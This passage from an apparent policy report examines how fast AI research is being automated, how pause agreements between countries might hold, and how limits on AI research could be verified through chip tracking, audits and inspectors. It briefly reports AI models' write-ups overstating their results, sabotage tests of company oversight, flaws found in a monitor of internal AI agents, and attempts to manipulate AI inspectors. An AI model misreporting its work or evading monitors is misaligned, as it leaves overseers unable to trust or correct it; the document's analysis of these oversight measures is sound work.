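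In a simplified version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, catching up takes ln(1 + *u*)/δ months. Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the initial ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply a *u* of about 3.9 and a δ of about 13%. Making the follower's own research four times as fast cuts *u* to just under 1 and the catch-up time to about 5.1 months. The full model gives a slightly longer time. The catch-up time falls by about half rather than three-quarters because extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not its copying.

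### How long the agreement lasts

The catch-up time is the period in which the leader must discover the cheating and restart its own research. As this period shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, and Gan asks when this becomes too expensive. In his main example, each country values mutual compliance at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and cheating without being caught in time at 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the open race resumes.

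A country then gains nothing by cheating if its chance of escaping detection is at most (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 68%. If inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of escaping for *w* months is e<sup>−*mw*</sup>, so *mw* has to be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. Together, these limits mean that the window *w* has to be at least 6.89 months.

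| Month of pause | Compute | Research pace at the same capability | Follower's catch-up time | Detection rate needed, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 4× | 2× | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 8× | 2.8× | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 16× | 4× | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. By then only 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause remain, which is how long the follower needs to catch up. Cheating after that point therefore wouldn't succeed before the leader restarted. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

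"Supportable" is a weak standard. It means that a country would not gain on average by cheating. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats still has a 68% chance of not being caught. Governments that wanted more confidence would need to spend more, and their agreement would end sooner.

The dates themselves are illustrative, as Gan says. The catch-up times come from assumptions about chips and copying, while the values that countries place on cooperation, racing and cheating have no evidence behind them. The month is very sensitive to some of these choices:

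- If compute doubles every three months, cooperation lasts to month 10.9.
- If the leader takes two months to restart after it detects cheating, the date is also month 10.9.
- If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible at the baseline monitoring cost.
- If both countries commit to the same safety research during the pause, and can verify it, cooperation lasts to month 25.5.

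Gan's model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive win. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting on schedule. If only the final milestone mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat. The model also takes chip production as given. A real pause might make new chips a worse investment, though companies would still want them for serving customers.

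The direction of the effect is more robust than the date. As long as compute grows and the follower's research benefits from it, a secret programme that starts later will need less time to catch up. Freezing chip production would keep the catch-up time constant in this model, so controls on fabs could help to preserve an agreement about research, even though it is uncertain how well they would slow the feedback loop by themselves.

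The AI Futures Project, which proposed a US-Chinese agreement with a five-year pause in Plan A, recognises that if such an agreement collapsed, the chips built in the meantime would make the renewed race faster and harder to control than the original. The group still favours building more chips under an agreement, because spare compute lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods, and because chips are easier to guard than algorithms. In Gan's model, spare compute has no such benefit, because safety research depends on the share of compute devoted to it, not on the total. The case for continued production depends on whether the countries could disable the extra chips if the agreement failed.

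### Slowing research in one country

When a leader slows down without an agreement, its rival keeps going. Gan compares several domestic rules in this situation, assuming that the leader's unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and, like the other risk targets, is an input to the model.

Two of the rules lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the global chance of one when the follower is racing. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance from 75% to 65% but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. A rule that makes the leader's researchers use older AI models lowers the leader's chance to 68% but raises the global chance to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch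 up, and the world then has two highly dangerous programmes running for longer.

Other ways of slowing down result in lower risk. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41%. A 12-month pause with continued safety research lowers it to 29%, but leaves the leader with no lead at the end. The risk therefore depends on the timing and length of a slowdown and on how much safety work is done during it.

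The harm from the two rules also depends on an assumption about how the danger ends. In the main version, the first country to reach the final milestone removes the risk from both programmes, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other, so delaying the leader also delays safety for everyone. If each programme instead remains dangerous until it reaches the milestone itself, the global risk is 99% in an unrestrained race, 99% under the risk ceiling and 97% under the older-model rule. Neither rule then makes the outcome worse, but neither improves it much.

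## Company data and experiments: how visible the automation of AI research is

Governments can respond to an acceleration in AI research only after someone notices it. People outside AI companies can learn about it by testing released models or reading what the companies choose to publish about their own work.

### Testing released models

In Owen and Bye's October 2026 test of whether models can invent a training method, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results and would have misled anyone who relied on them.

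Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one. Any test of this kind has this problem, because later models learn about a method in training once it is public, and the testers then need another secret one. The test also used only one method, which is a small sample.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and the judges may have favoured their own approach. The study took this approach because benchmarks mostly use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't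 yet do open-ended AI research* explains. Agents now make progress on such tasks, but much of AI research does not consist of them.

Benchmarks have other weaknesses too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, pointed out in July that most of the good benchmarks that ask agents to improve training algorithms have no human score for comparison, or only what a person managed in 8 or 40 hours. METR's *Notes* also describe a check on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, in which about half of the agents' repairs that passed the automatic tests were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

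All these tests measure how well AI works by itself. Research could speed up well before AI can work alone, because people work faster when AI does the coding and routine experiments. A poor score is therefore only weak evidence that research inside a company hasn't sped up. Outsiders also usually can't test a company's newest model, which its staff may have been using for months.

### Anthropic's figures

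Anthropic has published several measures of its own automation. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that contributors were merging eight times as much finished code per day into the shared codebase as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

Eight times as much code can produce much less than eight times as much research. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work is 1, and coding has a weight of *a*, eight times the code multiplies research output by 8<sup>*a*</sup>, which is 2 if *a* is a third and 2.8 if *a* is a half. If research instead needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half of everyone's time, the gain is smaller. Even if coding took no time, staff could only double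 their other work, so they could use only twice as much code and most of an eightfold increase would be wasted.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates the automation of each from 0 to 5. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this person does not have to understand the work.

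Staff surveys are weaker evidence. Anthropic used one in its February risk report to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey's sample was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

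From August to October 2026, METR had much better access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

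The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Yet it found that AI couldn't by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Research at Anthropic had apparently doubled in speed while AI would still have failed a test of full automation.

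Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Any rule that fixes those shares, like the one Gan modelled, would depend on that figure.

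Readers with privileged access got a more precise estimate of Anthropic's research speed-up than the public did. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

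### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's evidence is different. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short piece of text). Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity.

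On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for its base models, which have been through pretraining but no later training. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code kept out of their training. The loss (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

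An AI-driven feedback loop could produce such a bend, but so could other things. A LessWrong user, gw, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and could then apply two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused compute in quick succession. The record fits this explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although almost three years separate them. That long flat stretch makes the later change look steeper. The post also reports Ord's worry that the shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the sample of held-out text is small.

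Two broader indices of capability show no matching bend. On 5 December, METR offered a hypothesis to explain this, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It proposed that models differ in how well they use a long output, such as extended reasoning, and that loss doesn't measure this. For now, the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved abruptly, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

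A government would still want to see this kind of signal, and no outsider could have produced it, because the base models and the test text are both private. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) says that OpenAI hesitated to publish the figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. It published them anyway, nine months after the bend. Anthropic responded with its own curve on 4 December in a post by its chief science officer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which notes that AI companies rarely share such data.

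Pachocki also proposes that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and wait at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Loss would make an awkward limit by itself. It doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, which teaches them to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit and keep making its models more capable. Companies also split text into tokens differently and use different test data, so a loss of 0.5 can mean different things at different companies. Loss is more useful for tracking a single company over time.

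### Gauges a government could ask for

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, proposes fourteen metrics, most of which need a company's internal records. These six are the most relevant to monitoring the loop.

| Gauge | How a company would measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Compute spending as a share of all AI research spending | Companies may buy more compute for reasons unrelated to automation |
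| Use of compute | Share of computing that goes to running AI on the company's own research | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Researchers' time | Software logs hours spent coding, running experiments, directing AI and checking its output | A change of priorities can shift the pattern |
| Headcount | Personnel records, by team and seniority | Staff numbers may rise until automation is nearly complete |
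| Test of oversight | Testers tell an AI to sabotage research in a sealed environment and count how many attempts the company's systems catch | The AI might never try this unprompted |
| Defects | Reviewers sample AI-written code and analyses, and record errors and how long they went unnoticed | Reviewers miss some errors and disagree about others |

Capital share is easy to calculate but can be misleading. In Whitfill and Wu's data, wages shrank as a share of research spending over a decade in which compute became much cheaper, even though AI did very little research for most of that decade. A rising capital share would be stronger evidence of automation if the share of compute used to run AI researchers rose at the same time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also recommend interpreting the metrics together.

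Testing oversight is harder because the test environment has to resemble the company's real systems. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. They found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, as Bot Mutiny also reports. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

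Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report several of the sensitive metrics confidentially to government, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they would also hide whether one company was pulling ahead, which is one of the main things a government would want to know.

None of the fourteen metrics comes with a threshold for action. Bodkin and colleagues add that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published automation metrics would trigger limits. Choosing a threshold is difficult, and one respondent in a survey of 25 AI researchers that they cite warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself.

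### Asking staff to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose the comprehension audit, a measure with a built-in trigger. Independent auditors working inside a company choose a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it and then, at short notice, question the people responsible, much as examiners do in a thesis defence. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but they must answer from their own understanding.

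Between them, the staff must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main choices. They need only be very familiar with the findings and analysis. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since no one in the field can.

The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap in understanding is enough to fail. The company must then pause any release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until its staff have closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

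Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a share *f* of projects would fail an audit and the auditors choose *n* projects at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 99% chance requires 17 audits if *f* is 25% and 90 if *f* is 5%. Even at 5%, 17 audits would have a 58% chance of finding a failure, so a single failure is a reason to look further but weak evidence of how widespread the problem is.

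Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in more than 2,000 open-source software projects to see whether human attention is already declining. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before on far more code, which would explain much of the drop. If someone submits 2.83 times as much code and receives the same number of comments, comments per line fall to 35% of the earlier rate.

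Open-source projects are only a rough guide to what happens inside AI companies, but some researchers there describe the same trend. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

No company has tried a comprehension audit yet, and the grading rules would need trial runs. Audits also measure understanding, not speed. A team that could explain everything it did might still be working ten times as fast as last year. Audits would slow the loop only when research moved too fast for the people responsible to understand it. That may be when slowing it matters most, but a government worried about pace would also need a separate measure of speed.

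### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessments, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow the Californian law closely, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

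These laws cover models that a company has not released, but they don't require the company to report how much of its research AI is doing or how fast that research is going. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, or a model evading its developer's control. A company could double the speed of its research without creating a risk that meets this definition.

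The public learns even less than the state. The summaries on internal use are confidential, and the detailed public report on a new model is due only when the company makes the model available to others. If a company kept its best model for its own researchers, the state might receive a summary of the risks written by the company, and the public would have only the general framework.

### Relying on insiders

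Employees can see far more than outsiders learn through these laws, but sharing it is risky for them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

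The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information was shared and what the policies allowed. Companies have legitimate secrets, and some of the most informative evidence about automated research is also valuable to competitors. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may decide it is safer to tell an evaluator less.

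SB 53 gives some protection to staff whose job is managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to deal with it. The law does not include independent evaluators such as METR among these recipients.

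### How early the warning comes, and who gets it

Company staff can see an acceleration first, often while it is happening. An evaluator inside the company can see it some weeks later. The public waited nine months for OpenAI's loss record. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration came out about a year after the acceleration began.

Those delays were tolerable because AI still needed a lot of human help, but they would be much worse after full automation. The initial burst in the bumpy scenario would last about 17 or 18 months, and taking nine months to learn of the change and six to respond would use up 15 of them. To intervene during the burst, a government would need current data, preferably from before it began.

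At present, a monitor would depend on the companies for nearly all of this information. Anthropic gave METR access, but chose what to redact and dropped one of the checks. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to make this compulsory. A legal duty would remove the need for consent, but only for companies within that government's jurisdiction, so a US law would give Washington access to OpenAI but not to a developer in China.

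## Verification designs and detection tests: could limits on AI research be checked

Limits on a foreign developer would require an agreement with its government, and both sides would need a way to check for breaches. How hard it is to check depends first on how much equipment AI research needs.

### How little equipment research needs

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first attempt to measure how much computing power algorithmic improvements require. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated from the paper behind each one how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. About half of the improvements would still have been possible if every researcher had been limited to the speed of eight H100s, which fit in a single server.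 About half would also have been possible under a cap on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

A quarter of the improvements took almost no computing, because they did the same arithmetic faster and so nobody had to train a model to test them. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run's memory across chips, needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

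These figures leave out failed experiments, which papers seldom describe, and much of the later work of testing an idea on bigger models, but researchers under a cap would waste less computing power. The speed of the hardware used to develop a typical improvement has roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the median will be about 1,000 H100s in 2028.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that small experiments matter less than this suggests. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small models, separately and together, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They then tested how the gains change as models grow, and found two changes that help more at larger scale. One was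 the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. Together these account for 88% of the efficiency gain that the researchers could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

The extrapolation is from tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with size. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern may also arise because researchers expected to have more chips.

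Both studies cover the transformer. The original experiments ran on one machine with eight older chips, which by Barnett's figures had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and several hundredfold at those of 2023. The most valuable idea of the period therefore took little compute to find, but most of its value came from using it in bigger runs. Other ideas might look useless in a small test, so a researcher with few chips would miss them.

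"Scale" here doesn't always mean a large data centre, though. Gundlach and colleagues use a compute level of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for 2023. Running at 40% of their top speed, eight H100s would perform that many operations in about seven weeks, and 1,000 would take about nine hours. A small laboratory could therefore confirm a gain like the transformer's. It would need far more chips to confirm a method that helps only in runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which are thousands of times larger.

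### Four groups of checks

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help to check a ban on some kinds of AI research, without specifying which kinds. Eight are for covert projects, twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five are for declared chips. The other three would limit the spread of dangerous models and methods. Scher, like Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

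Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find a covert project. He takes as his model a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would add asylum for informants and their families. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors regularly meet staff in person, which makes it harder for an employer or a state to silence staff.

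AI projects have so far had many potential informants. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini names 1,254. Far fewer people might know about a breach, and that number will fall as AI takes over the work. Baker and colleagues mention that AI agents could be trained to refuse forbidden research and report it. Someone could remove that training, but they would then become another potential informant.

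For declared organisations, Scher's first choice is automated code review. An AI system would read a company's research code, experiment logs and internal documents, and report only whether they contained forbidden work. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. It would be harder to prove that the company had submitted all its code, and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system or induced it to ignore forbidden work.

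For declared chips, he would start by reviewing training runs for new methods. A group that discovered a better algorithm on a few hidden chips would want to use it in a large run, and the largest clusters would be under observation. Inspectors, or software acting for them, would check that every large run used only methods that were already known or had no bearing on frontier AI. This wouldn't prevent the discovery, or its use on a large secret cluster. But it fits how research works better than most of the list does, because it applies when a small project has to become a big one. It would also require a record of the methods each company knew when the agreement began, which companies now guard as trade secrets.

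The last group includes limits on models that can do AI research, which would deny a hidden project its workforce. Scher suggests capping code at perhaps 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. These limits would come late, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Governments could still try to stop such models from spreading, but according to IFP, well-resourced groups with state backing can already steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. IFP also estimates that Chinese and openly released models are only about eight months behind the American frontier. Limiting the spread of these models would therefore delay access to them by only months.

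Today a covert AI project needs experts as well as chips. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, and an intelligence agency could notice if some of the best changed jobs or stopped publishing. Once AI can do the research, a project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. The copy is easy to make and hard to trace, so inspectors must look for the chips. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. He also thinks automation has one advantage, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

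### Checking declared chips

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, break the problem into four claims that an inspecting country would want to confirm:

- The other country's developers used their declared chips in the way they reported.
- That use kept to the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large undeclared clusters.

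A country that wanted to cheat would choose whichever claim was hardest to check, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part. The proposals cover the use of thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues chose that threshold to leave small users alone, but it also excludes most of the experiments in Barnett's catalogue.

The simplest device is a power meter. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in big swings. Serving customers tends to use less power, and to use it more evenly, so meters can help distinguish the two. Finer sensors could help inspectors estimate how many operations the chips performed and compare the total with the operator's report. IFP says early evidence suggests that telling training from serving may be trivial if the operator isn't trying to mislead anyone. Whether it would work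 against an operator who is trying remains an open question. Estimates also have a margin of error, and in a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 1% is 1,000 chips, as many as the median improvement might need in 2028.

Inspectors could also re-run random stretches of a declared training run on chips they trust and see whether the results roughly match. IFP compares this to a tax audit, which deters fraud without examining every receipt. If 1% of the stretches were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A match is evidence that the reported work took place, but it doesn't rule out other work on the same chips, so Baker and colleagues pair re-running with sensors that account for the chips' total work.

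On-chip attestation could give more exact information. A chip with a built-in secret key produces a signed certificate of which code it ran and on what data. Some of Nvidia's chips already have a limited version, called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without revealing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of technology with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

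But inspectors would be relying on chips that belong to the party they are inspecting. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in comparable security features from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Another option is a trusted AI inspector, which would examine a company's code and data and answer one narrow question, such as whether a training run broke the agreement. Its memory would then be wiped, which is not possible with a human inspector. The company might try to manipulate the AI with carefully written text. IFP expects a constant contest between such tricks and the defences against them, and recommends comparing the AI's answers with those from other methods.

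*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes examining the secret data in a neutral data centre that the countries would build and guard together. During a training run, equipment at the company's site would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters that fix what the data was without revealing it. The company would later send the encrypted data to the neutral centre, where computers would confirm that it matched the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

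| Method | What it could establish | State of development in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power metering | Whether chips are training a model or serving customers, and roughly how much work they do | Works on cooperative operators in early tests; untested against determined cheating | Small experiments fall within the margin of error |
| Re-running samples | Whether a declared run took place as reported | Research protocols exist, but the jointly secured clusters do not | Says nothing about other work on the chips |
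| On-chip attestation | Which code and data a chip used | Limited versions are on sale | Security flaws are common and hard to repair |
| AI inspectors | Whether secret material breaks a specific rule | Early research | The inspected party may manipulate the AI |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know and whether they talk |

Only the design in the last row of the table is ready. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but probably could within a few years with a serious effort. Devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design and install. New features inside the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. More than a year later, IFP still says that none of these technologies is mature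 and that barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

IFP proposes to speed this up with shared test hardware, a pilot data centre built for verification, and prizes. In one proposed contest, teams would make mock agreements about how to use their clusters, then win money for breaking an agreement undetected or for catching another team breaking one. IFP admits this would be a mild test, because national intelligence services would have far more skill and money than the contestants.

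"A few years" is longer than the 17 or 18 months that the initial software burst might last, so the work would have to start well before the burst. Some rules might also be impossible to check with any technology. IFP's example is a rule that allows reinforcement learning only when its aim is to make a model safer. Compliance depends on the developer's intention, and the same method can also make a model more capable. This complicates IFP's own version of pacing, which would move resources from risky automated research to safety work. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a company had cut its total training but not what the remaining training was for.

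### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a hardware-based agreement into three problems: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect monitoring known chips to remain feasible even if a breach comes to need far fewer of them, because inspectors could have a site shut down if they couldn't settle their doubts about it. New chips should also be manageable, since so few companies make them that governments could track each chip from the factory. Undeclared chips would become harder to find, because a breach that needed fewer chips could use a smaller site.

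The best direct evidence comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, and finding all the larger data centres doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program would also flag.

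A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts, or roughly a kilowatt per chip including the equipment around it. Data centres of this size can be identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling. Large arrays of cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, and they usually serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data centre for 10,000 H100s takes up only about 2,000 square metres, so its towers are unusual for a building of its size. Smaller data centres can use the same kinds of cooling as many other commercial buildings, which makes them impossible to distinguish in satellite images.

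Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which investigators could work through, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Other users, including smelters and cryptocurrency mines, also draw steady power, so even a large load isn't enough to identify an AI data centre.

Epoch AI used public information, including satellite images, building permits and company documents, to locate data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a broader search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Ownership doesn't reveal where a chip is, but an inspector would know which company to ask.

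Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million are in the Chinese total and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That gives a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, because it assumes that a single owner has nearly all the missing chips.

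The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on one open study and applies when nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if a state is trying to hide sites, nobody can rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to keep secret. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Combining methods also helps. If satellites, financial records and informants each had a 40% chance of exposing a site, and their failures were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one exposed it.

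Even without deliberate secrecy, the smallest amount of hardware that detection can find is far more than research needs. Ten thousand H100s are 1,250 times the equipment that sufficed for half of Barnett's improvements, and ten times his projected median for 2028. They are also enough for serious training. At 40% of full speed, they would perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in three months, roughly a third of the threshold in the revoked US reporting rule.

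The gap is likely to grow, because each year it takes less compute to reach a given level of capability. Barnett uses an estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. IFP puts the improvement at tenfold or more when it includes gains from better data and from training after pretraining. A dangerous project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only 10,000 in about two years at the slower rate, or in one year at the faster rate. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small projects benefit less than these averages suggest, which would give inspectors somewhat more time.

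Baker and colleagues accept that no system can hold back a fixed level of capability forever. They think verification should cover the most advanced systems long enough for others to understand them and prepare defences. If more time is needed, they suggest limits on making and acquiring AI hardware, and possibly on algorithmic experiments that use a lot of compute.

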